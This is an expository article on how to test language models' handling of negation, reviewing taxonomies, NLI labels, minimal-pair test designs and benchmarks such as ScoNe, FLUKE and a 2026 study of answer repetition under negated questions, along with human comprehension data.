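*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav et al., 2025) sorts negations by how a sentence expresses them. Some use an operator, either a separate word ("not", "no", "none") or an affix ("un-", "dis-", "-less"). Others are part of a word's meaning, as in "refuse", "lack" and "fail". *From No to Know* (Vatsa, Bharati et al., 2025) adds pronouns such as "nobody" and constructions such as commands ("Don't go!") and conditions ("If you don't come, I'll be sad").

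Negation cues that are separate words are usually the easiest to label, but a cue does not always negate anything. Vatsa and colleagues give the tag question "You're coming, aren't you?" as one example, where the speaker expects a "yes". A program that treats every "n't" as a reversal would mislabel it.

Affixes such as "un-" and "in-" need checking word by word. Petcu and colleagues treat "impossible" and "not possible" as equivalent, which is right for that word. But "unhappy" is stronger than "not happy", because a person can be neither happy nor unhappy. "Inflammable" means the same as "flammable".

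Negative words also differ in whether they imply that something did not happen. "The parcel failed to arrive" means it did not arrive. "Deny" is on the same list of negative words as "fail", but a man who denies breaking a kettle may still have broken it.

Two claims are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true, like "The door is open" and "The door is closed". They are contrary if they can't both be true but can both be false. "The soup is good" and "The soup is bad" are contrary because the soup may be average, so "not good" does not strictly mean "bad".

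The same applies to "should". If a shop is free to choose whether to refund a customer who returns a kettle late, "The shop should refund her" and "The shop should not refund her" are both false. A model can therefore answer "no" to both without contradicting itself, and a test that requires one "yes" and one "no" would count those consistent answers as a failure. For contrary claims like these, only two "yes" answers are inconsistent. A tester who wants exactly one "yes" needs to pair "The shop should not refund her" with its contradictory, "The shop may refund her".

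In NLI, these distinctions fix the labels as follows:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is not open. | The door is closed. | entailment | "Open" and "closed" are contradictory. |
| The soup is not good. | The soup is bad. | neutral | "Good" and "bad" are only contrary. |
| The soup is bad. | The soup is not good. | entailment | Contrary claims can't both be true. |
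| The parcel failed to arrive. | The parcel arrived. | contradiction | "Failed to" reverses the verb. |
| He denied breaking the kettle. | He broke the kettle. | neutral | The denial may be false. |
| Staff must not open the box. | Staff have to leave the box closed. | entailment | "Not" applies to the opening. |
| Staff do not have to open the box. | Staff have to leave the box closed. | neutral | "Not" applies to the obligation. |

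The right answer also depends on the task. In a sentiment test, "The soup is not good" is negative, because reviewers who write this are normally complaining. In the NLI item above, some readers will accept "bad" for the same reason. The model and the people who check the labels should get the same instructions on whether to judge by strict logic or by what a speaker probably means.

### Arranging the items

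A negation test needs equal numbers of each answer among items with a negation cue and among items without one. It also needs items in which the cue does not negate what the question asks about. In this example, the question is always "Is the door open?"

| | Answer: yes | Answer: no |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | The door is open and the lamp is on. | The door is closed and the lamp is on. |
| Cue on the lamp | The door is open and the lamp is not on. | The door is closed and the lamp is not on. |
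| Cue on the door | The door is not closed and the lamp is on. | The door is not open and the lamp is on. |

These six sentences contain four minimal pairs. Adding "not" to the lamp should leave the answer alone, and adding it to the door should reverse the answer. Three simple but wrong rules all get four of the six items right, and only the results for each row tell them apart:

| Rule | No cue | Cue on the lamp | Cue on the door |
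|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore "not" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer "no" if there is a "not" anywhere | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Reverse the answer if there is a "not" anywhere | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Without the items that negate the lamp, the rule that always reverses the answer would get a perfect score. Many negation tests leave such items out.

The tester repeats the grid with other cues, such as "isn't", "no longer" and "by no means", and reports the failure rate for each. Half of the items should ask about the lamp, so that the model can't succeed by reading only the first clause. The objects and properties should vary too, but each pair of properties has to be contradictory. "Quiet" and "noisy" wouldn't work, because an object can be neither.

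Minimal pairs can also test search engines. Petcu and colleagues built a test in which each item has two queries that differ only in a negation and two documents, one for each query. The system passes an item if it ranks the right document higher for both queries, which random ranking would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-4o-mini produced the items, and two people checked 5% of them. They put the accuracy of the document matches at only 71% to 77%, so a low score may partly reflect bad items.

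### A negation test that measured distraction

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) presented an early and widely used test of how irrelevant negation affects a model. They attributed 13% of a sample of a strong NLI model's errors to negation words that had led it to wrongly predict "contradiction". To test this weakness on a large scale, they added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The added clause is always true, so the correct label stays the same.

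The accuracy of the six models Naik and colleagues tested fell by about 23 percentage points on average. The models wrongly predicted "neutral" more often. If "not" had misled them, they should have predicted "contradiction" more often, but they did not. The researchers suggest that the extra words mattered more than the negation, because they made the hypothesis less similar to the premise.

Another of their tests, which adds the negation-free clause "and true is true", supports this explanation. On the part of MultiNLI whose genres match the training data, the six models averaged 70.5% on the original items, 53.3% with "and true is true" and 47.2% with "and false is not true". An irrelevant clause without negation therefore accounts for about 17 of the 23 points lost. The other 6 may be due to "not", but "false" and the clause's greater length could also have contributed.

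They then retrained two of the models on data that included the added clause. One of them, a simple baseline, recovered almost completely, scoring 68.9% on the negation test. When the clause was "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%, because it had learned to disregard one particular phrase.

Naik and colleagues themselves class this as a distraction test, and ignoring an irrelevant clause is a useful ability. But a model that ignores every "not" could do very well on it, because the cue is always outside the relevant scope, as in the items above that negate the lamp, and never reverses the answer. D'Amour and colleagues used the same test, so their near-zero correlation between held-out accuracy and "negation" concerns resistance to an irrelevant clause and is weak evidence about understanding "not".

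A better item would put the negation where it changes the label. One of the original hypotheses, "The country's history has been turbulent", follows from its premise. Changing "has been" to "has not been" should change the label to "contradiction", so a model that ignores "not" will fail.

### Repeated answers in recent models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, directly negate the relation that the question asks about. A model answers "What is the capital of India?" and then, in a separate query, "What is not the capital of India?" It should name a different city the second time.

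The questions came from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits test knowledge of facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning about invented people and places, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images. RippleEdits uses unfinished sentences instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is". A program identified the relation to negate and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", leaving any accompanying text or image unchanged.

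This produced 126,756 pairs. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna then checked whether each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous, and whether the negation covered the whole original claim. It rejected 17.1% of the pairs, which left 105,048. Of the questions that failed the scope check, 84% contained "never", mostly because the word adds a claim about time. Calcutta, for example, is not the capital of India, but it was the capital of British India until 1911, so it is a doubtful answer to "What is never the capital of India?"

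Three of the researchers checked 240 pairs themselves. All three agreed on scope for only 77% of the pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched their majority verdict for 85%. Much of the disagreement concerned "never", which makes it the least reliable of the four cues for a test.

They scored the answers with three measures, applied in sequence:

- Original accuracy is the share of the plain questions that the model answers correctly.
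- Answer change rate is the share of those correct cases in which the model gives a different answer to the negated question.
- Category preservation rate is the share of the changed answers that are of the right kind, such as a city when the question asks for a city.

Out of 1,000 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 would answer the original question correctly in about 543. Its answer would change in 327 of those, and in 312 the change would be of the right kind. Because the test starts from correct answers, not knowing the capital can't explain a failure. But each model is then tested on a different set of negated questions, so small differences between models mean little.

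Llama and OLMo accept only text, so Yoon and colleagues average those models' scores over four benchmarks and the other models' scores over six. The table adds an average over the four text benchmarks for every model, calculated from the scores Yoon and colleagues report for each benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original accuracy | Answer change, as reported | Answer change, text only | Category preservation |
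|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 45.5 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 54.8 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 56.5 | 97.8 |

Even the best model repeated its original answer in more than a third of the cases. On text alone, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than OLMo 3-7B, a small open model, even though Luna answered far more of the plain questions correctly. When models changed their answer, they nearly always chose an answer of the right kind.

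The rates vary a lot between benchmarks. No model changed more than 43% of its answers on SynthWorlds, although the models can't have memorised facts about the benchmark's invented names. SynthWorlds is by far the smallest part of the data, with 840 pairs.

None of the three measures checks whether the new answer is true. If a person has had two occupations and the model names the second after "is not", the answer counts as changed and of the right kind, but it is wrong. For PhantomWiki, the researchers avoided this by keeping only questions with a single right answer. On the other benchmarks, the share of properly handled negations may be somewhat lower than the answer change rate.

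### Whether a repeated answer is always an error

"Madrid" is a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" if the question is taken literally. But hardly anyone would ask this question, and a reader might reasonably suspect a mistake, such as "not" for "now". A model that answers "Madrid" may have recognized the negation but treated it as unintended. Yoon and colleagues told the checking model to accept questions that would be unusual in conversation, and they do not report how people answer them.

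The open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied between models. This fits the explanation that models treat the negation as a typing error, because a question with a famous answer looks more like a quiz question with a typo.

The idea that models suspect a typing error fits other results less well. "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" is an unfinished statement, and completing it with his real occupation makes it false. Yet the models repeated their original answers on RippleEdits in 47% to 87% of cases. Models also show a pattern that suspecting a typing error would not produce. They tend to favour one answer to negated questions of a given type, and in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, they changed their original answer less often when it was the favoured one.

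Some of the repeated answers may still be reasonable guesses about what the user meant. A tester could estimate how many by rewording the request as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain", which few readers would take as asking for the capital. The tester could also have people answer the original questions under the same instructions.

For the open models, Yoon and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They do not state whether any model was allowed to reason in writing before it answered. This could matter, because a model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" has a chance to correct itself. The results may therefore not hold under other settings, or for stronger models, since neither closed model was its maker's strongest at the time.

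GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own. On a sample of answers from Gemma 3-12B, its verdicts on repetition matched the researchers' majority verdict 98% of the time, so they are probably reliable for this simple question.

### What happens inside the models

Yoon and colleagues examined four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, to find out why models repeat themselves. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons transform the information at each token. The model forms its answer at the last token of the prompt.

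They traced the cue's effect by activation patching, which swaps internal values between a negated prompt and its plain counterpart. If a swap on one path moves the model back towards "Madrid", that path carries some of the effect. The direct path from the cue to the last token carried very little. The cue mainly influenced words such as "the capital of" in early layers, and those words influenced the last token in the middle layers.

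Negation shifted the internal values at the last token in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting the average shift at one middle layer of Gemma 3-12B restored the original answer in 41.8% of the cases the model had handled correctly, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.5-9B (from 1.1% to 11.6%). It was absent at the corresponding layer in Llama 3.1-8B, although Llama responded most at a different layer. The account that follows is therefore clearest for the Gemma models.

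In later layers, some attention heads that normally retrieve the answer attend less to "Spain". Others attend more to "the capital of", which helps to keep the answer a city. Certain neurons then make particular cities, such as Paris, more likely, and these are much the same cities whichever one the question rules out. So the model makes Madrid less likely and a few cities more likely, but doesn't seem to identify Madrid as the answer and then exclude it. This usually works, but it can fail if Madrid remains too likely or is itself one of the cities the neurons promote.

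The failures support this account in part. One important attention head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Negation affected the model's processing in both cases. For cases in which Gemma 3-12B always repeated its answer, the researchers then doubled the change that negation made to 256 selected neurons. Repetition fell from 100% to 58.6%. Changing the attention heads as well lowered it only to 57.6%, so more than half of these failures remained.

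The link with confidence is also less well explained than the rest. If the model keeps confident answers under negation because it retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval paths should give the original answer more support in failures than in successes. The researchers did not find this in any of the four models.

### Retraining and what it left untested

Yoon and colleagues used these findings to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). Let s(q) be the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer to question q, and let q′ be the negated question. The training target is

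s(q) + β [s(q′) − s(q)], with β ≥ 1.

The term in brackets is the change that negation already makes, and β exaggerates it. The method chooses β so that another token outscores the original one by a margin that grows with the model's confidence in its original answer. The model then learns to reproduce these exaggerated scores.

They trained Gemma 3-12B on negated PopQA questions with ALiT and three more common methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a specified alternative answer, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to prefer an alternative over the original. Answer diversity in the table is 100% minus the share of the most frequent answer within a category.

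| Method | Answer change, PopQA | Answer change, other five benchmarks | Category preservation, PopQA | Answer diversity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 46.9 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 86.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95 | 89.4 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 99.2 | 42.8 | 73.6 |

ALiT improved the answer change rate even on benchmarks the model had not trained on. The model's average on four general ability tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

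The other methods show that a single measure can mislead. DPO changed every answer on PopQA, but more than half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning scored very well on both change and category, but about 92% of its answers within a category were the same. A model that answers "Paris" to every negated question about a capital can score this well, because it is wrong only when the question is about France. When the original answer was also the most frequent answer to negated questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced the change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. A negation test should therefore include enough questions for which the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

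Every negated question in this benchmark requires a different answer from the original question. A model that had learned to change its answer whenever it saw "not" would therefore pass, and the improvement after ALiT could have come from this shortcut. Questions such as "What is the capital of Spain, not of Portugal?" would help to detect it, because the answer should still be "Madrid".

### Negation edits in other tasks

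Few people ask for a city that is not a capital, so negation is also worth testing in more ordinary text. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses edited versions of existing test items for six tasks, with about 100 negation items per task. GPT-4o made the edits, and people checked whether each edited item was still solvable and whether its answer had changed.

For the sentence "They were afraid of the robots", their negation category includes "not afraid", "afraid of none", "seldom afraid", "fearless" and "not unafraid". The last is a double negation, so the category's scores don't measure single negation alone.

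One of the edited maths problems is about a class of 12 boys and 12 girls. In the original, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school sports team. The question is how many students are not on a team, and the answer is 17. In the edited version, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on a team, so the answer is 4 + 3 = 7. A model that misses the added "not", or recalls the published problem instead, will still answer 17.

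Otmakhova and colleagues measure what they call unrobustness:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

For tasks with right and wrong answers, oᵢ is 1 if the model gets the original item i right and 0 if it doesn't, and mᵢ is the same for the edited item. U is therefore the percentage of items on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 10 of 100 items change in each direction, U is 20 even though accuracy is the same. These are the results for negation on four of the tasks, using partial credit for the recognition of names:

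| Model | Recognising names | Resolving pronouns | Maths problems | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 3.9 | 24.5 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 4.6 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 30.6 | 9.0 | 23.0 |

Negation caused more changes than any other kind of edit on maths problems and instructions. It had little effect on recognising names, as one would expect, because "not" rarely changes whether "Iceland" is a place. Otmakhova and colleagues also describe all the models they tested as sensitive to negation in sentiment classification and in detecting contradictions in dialogue.

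The high scores for instructions are hard to interpret. In one item, the edit changes a limit on the number of words in capitals from "less than 10" to "more than 10". A model may understand the new instruction and still write too few such words, because it is harder to satisfy. The edit also replaces a word with its opposite and adds no negation cue. A control could set the same target without the negation edit, for example by asking for "at least 11" such words.

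Some of the changes may also be random. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a temperature of 1, where the same prompt can produce different answers, while the other three ran at 0. Running the original items twice would show how high U is without any edit.

### Where the results disagree

A U of 22 isn't directly comparable with the repetition rates of 37% to 71% in Yoon and colleagues' results because the two numbers have different denominators. Every negation in Yoon and colleagues' test requires a new answer, compared with only 49% of those in Otmakhova and colleagues' pronoun task. The model chooses between two candidates in the pronoun task, so one that ignored every negation would have a U of about 49. The average U over all eight models tested was 24.4. Even if all the changes counted in that average came from items that needed a new answer, the models would have failed on at most half of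 those items. That upper limit falls within the range that Yoon and colleagues found, so the tests don't clearly conflict.

The results also seem to conflict on the effect of model size. The answer change rate of the Gemma 3 models rises from 39.1% to 62.6% between the 4B and 27B versions. Otmakhova and colleagues, however, conclude that scale mainly helps with superficial edits. On their maths problems, Llama 3.1's U for negation is 22 with 8 billion parameters, 17 with 70 billion and 18 with 405 billion. But with 100 items, the 95% margin of error around a U of 18 is about 7.5 points either way, so a moderate improvement could easily go undetected.

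The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, did better than the others on negated maths problems but no better on instructions or pronouns. Writing out the steps may help more when the negation changes a quantity that the model has to calculate. Warning GPT-5 that an item contained a negation did not consistently improve its results.

Tests with images also seem to conflict. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) present NegBench, a benchmark covering 18 tasks and kinds of data, including images, video and medical data. Petcu and colleagues report that performance on it is often no better than chance. But in Yoon and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 73.7% of the negated GQA questions and 68.6% of the negated PTR questions, a higher share than on any of the text benchmarks.

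The type of model probably explains much of this. Yoon and colleagues say the earlier result concerns models based on CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space and measures how well they match. According to Vatsa and colleagues, such models can treat the things in a picture in isolation and miss how the words relate them. A CLIP-based model may therefore rate "a table without a cup" as a fairly good match for a picture of a cup. A model that writes answers to questions about an image works differently, and when asked what colour a shirt is not, it can choose from many acceptable answers. Neither result is much evidence of how the other type of model would do on the same items.

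## Testing double negation

A second negation can undo the first, so a model that reverses its answer whenever it sees "not" will get many doubly negated sentences wrong. But "double negation" refers to three constructions that require different answers, and a tester who mixes them will count some correct answers as failures.

### Nested negation, understatement and negative concord

In nested negation, one negation cue is inside the scope of another. "It is not true that the pump did not start" means that the pump started. So does "The pump did not fail to start", where the verb "fail" is one of the negations. Sentences like these have a clear answer and can form the core of the test.

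Understatement, or litotes, negates a word that is itself negative, as in "She is not unhappy". This is weaker than "She is happy", because "happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, meaning that someone can be neither. The two negations cancel when the opposites are contradictory, meaning that exactly one must be true, so "not impossible" means "possible".

In negative concord, two or more negative words express a single negation. The Italian sentence "Gianni non ha comprato niente" contains two but means Gianni bought nothing. Some dialects of English also use negative concord. Vatsa and colleagues give the African American English example "I ain't got no money". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gives "nobody don't say nothing", in which three negative words express one negation.

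| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It is not true that the pump did not start. | The pump started. | entailment |
| A repair is not impossible. | A repair is possible. | entailment |
| She is not unhappy. | She is happy. | neutral |
| She is happy. | She is not unhappy. | entailment |
| I didn't see nobody. | I saw somebody. | depends on the speaker |

For Standard English, "entailment" may be the wrong choice for the last label. *Undercompression errors as evidence for conceptual primitives* gives the usual account, in which "John did not buy nothing" means that he bought something, but experiments suggest that speakers of Standard English often understand such sentences differently.

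In *Asymmetries in the Acceptability and Felicity of English Negative Dependencies* (Blanchette and Lukyanenko, 2019), 30 American English speakers read sentences such as "The news anchor didn't warn nobody about the floods", followed by a consequence that fitted the meaning "warned nobody". On seven-point scales, they gave the sentences a median of 3 for naturalness and the consequences a median of 7 for making sense. They gave a median of 1 to consequences that clashed with a "nobody" in an "if" clause, so they weren't simply approving every consequence. They also said they hardly ever used negative concord themselves.

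The consequences favoured the reading with one negation, so this experiment doesn't show which reading people choose without a context. But Blanchette and Lukyanenko cite three earlier studies in which Standard English speakers reliably preferred the reading with one negation for "I didn't see nobody" and the reading with two for "Nobody didn't see me". According to *Looks at what isn't there*, context can lead people to either reading of "She didn't answer nothing in that interview".

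Sentences with negative concord therefore don't belong in a test of nested negation. They can go in a separate invariance test, labeled by people who speak the dialect. For example, changing "I ain't got no money" to "I don't have any money" should not change the answer to "Does the speaker have money?" A model that cancels every pair of negative words will fail this test. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Gemma use negative concord less than human speakers do, but measuring usage can't replace this test, because a model could understand a construction it seldom writes.

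Understatements such as "not unhappy" need graded labels. A tester can ask the model to rate how happy the person described is from 1 to 7, and require "not unhappy" to score higher than "unhappy" and no higher than "happy". More exact labels should come from human ratings, since speakers differ in whether they use "not bad" as faint or high praise. The test should also include "unhappy" and "not happy" on their own. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy when the same negation was written as a prefix instead of "not", so a failure on "not unhappy" may come from the prefix alone.

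### Four items that separate four rules

Suppose the question is always "Did the pump start?" A model might ignore negation, answer "no" whenever it finds a negation cue, or reverse the answer once for each cue. The correct rule is to reverse the answer only for cues whose scope includes the pump starting.

| Item | Ignore negation | Any cue means "no" | Count cues | Respect scope (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
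| The pump did not start. | yes | no | no | no |
| It is not true that the pump did not start. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The pump that was not serviced did not start. | yes | no | yes | no |
| The pump that was not serviced started. | yes | no | no | yes |

As with the door and lamp items, the three wrong rules have the same accuracy, here 50%, so only the pattern of answers distinguishes them.

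The usual set of nested double negations can't distinguish a model that tracks scope from one that only counts negation cues. Let k be the number of cues in a sentence and s the number whose scope includes the verb "start". The correct answer is "yes" if s is even, while a model that counts cues answers "yes" if k is even. In a nested sentence, every cue has the verb in its scope, so k = s and the two rules agree however many cues there are. Adding one cue whose scope excludes the verb, as the clause "that was not serviced" does in the last two items, makes k = s + 1, so the rules always disagree. Adding two such cues would make them agree again.

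A test set that contains only nested double negations is weaker still. The answer is always "yes", so a model that ignores negation gets a perfect score. Adding single negations lowers that model's score, but not the score of a model that just counts negations.

Real models may also follow a rule that isn't in the table. A model might detect whether any cue applies to the starting statement and then reverse the answer once, even if two cues apply. It would answer "no", "no", "no", "yes" and fail only on the nested item. Its average over the four items would be 75%, which hides a complete failure on double negation.

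The four items need controls. A model that answers "no" to everything gives the same answers as one that treats any negation cue as a "no", and a model that always answers "yes" gives the same answers as one that ignores negation. Adding "The pump started" and "The pump stayed off" distinguishes these cases. Plausibility can also interfere, because an unserviced pump is less likely to start. A model that guesses from plausibility would get the last item wrong without counting the negation cues. Replacing "serviced" with "painted" in half of the sets would reveal this.

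### ScoNe

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on the same idea. Each NLI item has a premise and a hypothesis that differ in one noun. In the examples below, X is "a horse" in the premise and "a racehorse" in the hypothesis. Falling off a horse doesn't imply falling off a racehorse, but not falling off any horse does imply not falling off a racehorse. A negation with the noun in its scope therefore changes the label. Other pairs go from the specific noun to the general one, and their labels are reversed.

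| Condition (1,202 items each) | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No negation | The cowboy fell off X. | neutral |
| One, not scoped | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off X. | neutral |
| Two, not scoped | The cowboy, who was not very old, was not proud that he fell off X. | neutral |
| Two scoped | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off X. | neutral |
| One scoped | The cowboy did not fall off X. | entailment |
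| One scoped, one not | The cowboy did not fall off X, but the competition was not too important. | entailment |

The next table compares three simple rules with three of the results from 2023. The first DeBERTa model (a relative of BERT) was trained on three large NLI data sets, and the second was also trained on MoNLI, whose items contain at most one negation. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, was given the best of twelve prompts, which included worked examples and a request for written reasoning. The figures are percentages, and the averages for the rules and for DeBERTa are calculated from the six rows.

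| Condition | Ignore negation | Count cues | Reverse once if any cue is scoped | DeBERTa | DeBERTa + MoNLI | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 |
| One, not scoped | 100 | 0 | 100 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 |
| Two, not scoped | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| Two scoped | 100 | 100 | 0 | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 |
| One scoped | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 69 |
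| One scoped, one not | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 43 |
| Average | 67 | 67 | 83 | 58 | 82 | 82 |

DeBERTa behaved much like a model that ignores negation. Its apparent best result, 91.0% on double negation, fits this pattern because two negations leave the label unchanged, so a model can ignore both and still answer correctly. After training on MoNLI, the model handled single negation perfectly and usually disregarded negations outside the relevant scope, but it failed on almost every double negation because it reversed the label only once.

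That model and InstructGPT both average 82%, but their weaknesses are nearly opposite. InstructGPT did well where it could ignore negation and still be right, and poorly where exactly one negation affected the answer.

DeBERTa reached 100% in all six conditions once its training included ScoNe's training items. The test items used different nouns, so the model had not just memorised word pairs. But the test and training items had the same kinds of sentence structure, so the score doesn't show how the model would do on "The pump did not fail to start".

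The NLI format caused part of InstructGPT's trouble. She and colleagues tested this with 74 sets of three unfinished stories, such as one about Glen, who is or isn't a fan of maths and learns that he must take calculus. InstructGPT's continuations fitted the story in 92% of cases without examples and 95% with them. These results show that the model could use a single negation, but none of the stories contains two nested negations, so they don't test whether it understood that two negations cancel.

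*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports more recent ScoNe scores. Without examples or training on the task, Llama 3.2 scored 49.2% with 1 billion parameters and 53.4% with 3 billion, close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 62.8% and 64.4%. When such models were fine-tuned on ScoNe's own training set, their scores were again close to 100%.

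Tan and Blanco also trained the models to predict whether the next sentence of a text contains a negation, which raised the larger Llama model's score to as much as 64.4%. They report only averages over the six conditions, and a model that ignores negation would average about 67%. On the negated half of MoNLI, which supplied the items for the "one scoped" condition, the same Llama model rose only from 48.5% to 50.0%. Most of its improvement on ScoNe therefore probably came from the other five conditions, and in four of those the negations don't change the label. BERT and RoBERTa scored 6.0% on the negated half of MoNLI, which suggests that they mostly ignored negation.

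These models are all small, so their scores are a poor guide to what a frontier model would do. Larger tests show some evidence of trouble, but they mix different things. Otmakhova and colleagues include "not unafraid" among their negation edits but don't score it separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. A rate of exactly 100% could come from models giving the same answer every time as easily as from misreading. Anyone can put the four pump items to a current model in a few minutes, which would give a more direct answer.

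### Testing double negation with a pronoun

A test can also avoid asking the model a question. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, use the fact that "it" normally needs something to refer to. They compared three contexts:

- The farmer owned a cow.
- The farmer didn't own a cow.
- It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow.

The next sentence is always "It was just away on the meadow." This makes sense after the first and last contexts, where there is a cow, but not after the second. A model that understands double negation should therefore satisfy

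p(continuation | double negation) > p(continuation | single negation),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the words of the continuation after that context. The score is the share of items for which this holds, and guessing would give 50%.

The study tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two older OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. All six preferred the plain context to the single negation. Three had trouble with the double negation, and the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models preferred the single negation to it. Of the 104 people who chose between the same sentences, 85 passed the attention checks. Participants also did worse on the double negation than on the plain comparison, but reliably better than chance.

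A possible objection is that "It was not the case that" is so rare and complicated that the models might predict any continuation badly after it, whether or not they understand that the negations cancel. To test this, Zhu and colleagues added "In fact" to the start of the continuation, assuming this would help the models process the double negation. If rarity and complexity were the problem, accuracy should rise, and it did for most of the models.

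But "In fact" also reversed the easy comparison. All six models now preferred "The farmer didn't own a cow" to "The farmer owned a cow" as the context for a sentence about the cow. People's choices hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on particular words and don't track the scope of negation systematically.

The reversal does show that the words "In fact" had a strong effect. It is less useful as a control for rarity, because the phrase may simply be more common after a denial of any kind. The improvement on double negation could then have the same cause as the new error on the plain sentence. A cleaner comparison would keep the unusual opening and change only the inner negation:

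- It was not the case that the farmer owned a cow.
- It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow.

Both have the same rare frame, but only the second allows "It was just away on the meadow". The method also requires access to the model's probabilities for given text, which many companies don't provide for their newest models. Testers have to ask those models a question instead.

### How well people do

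People find some of these sentences hard too, so a test should compare a model's failure rate with a human rate. De-Dios-Flores (2019), in *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations*, measured how acceptable native speakers find such sentences. In one experiment, 28 people read sentences word by word, at 400 milliseconds per word, and had two seconds to say whether each was well-formed English.

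| Arrangement | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single negation | The authors that the critics recommended have never received acknowledgment ... | over 80% |
| One negation in each clause | The authors that no critics recommended have never received acknowledgment ... | over 60% |
| Double negation | No authors that the critics recommended have never received acknowledgment ... | under 30% |

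The middle arrangement, as in "The pump that was not serviced did not start", negates two claims once each, so de-Dios-Flores distinguishes it from double negation. Even so, people accepted it less often than a single negation. They may have briefly tried to combine the two cues, much as a model that counts cues would. The results were similar when people could take their time, so haste doesn't fully explain the lower acceptance.

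A reader can dislike a sentence and still understand it, so these figures are not error rates. De-Dios-Flores cites an older comprehension study that used up to five negative words per sentence, in which two negatives considerably increased reading time and errors. In *Nobody Doesn't Like Negative Concord*, English speakers learning an invented language also found it harder to treat two negative words as two negations than as one.

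Some sentences mislead most readers. *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences* discusses "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which people take as advice to treat every head injury. It literally means that even the most trivial head injury can be ignored. Several people labeling such a sentence independently may all give the same wrong answer. Sentences like this belong in a separate set, with one label for the literal meaning and another for the meaning the speaker probably intended.

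Context makes double negation easier. According to de-Dios-Flores, one study found that phrases like "not impossible" caused no special difficulty when the preceding text led readers to expect a negative. Writers also tend to use double negation to deny a negative statement that someone has already made. A tester can imitate this with "The log says that the pump did not start. That is not true." If a model gets this right but fails on "It is not true that the pump did not start", it can cancel one negation with another but has trouble when they are nested in one sentence.

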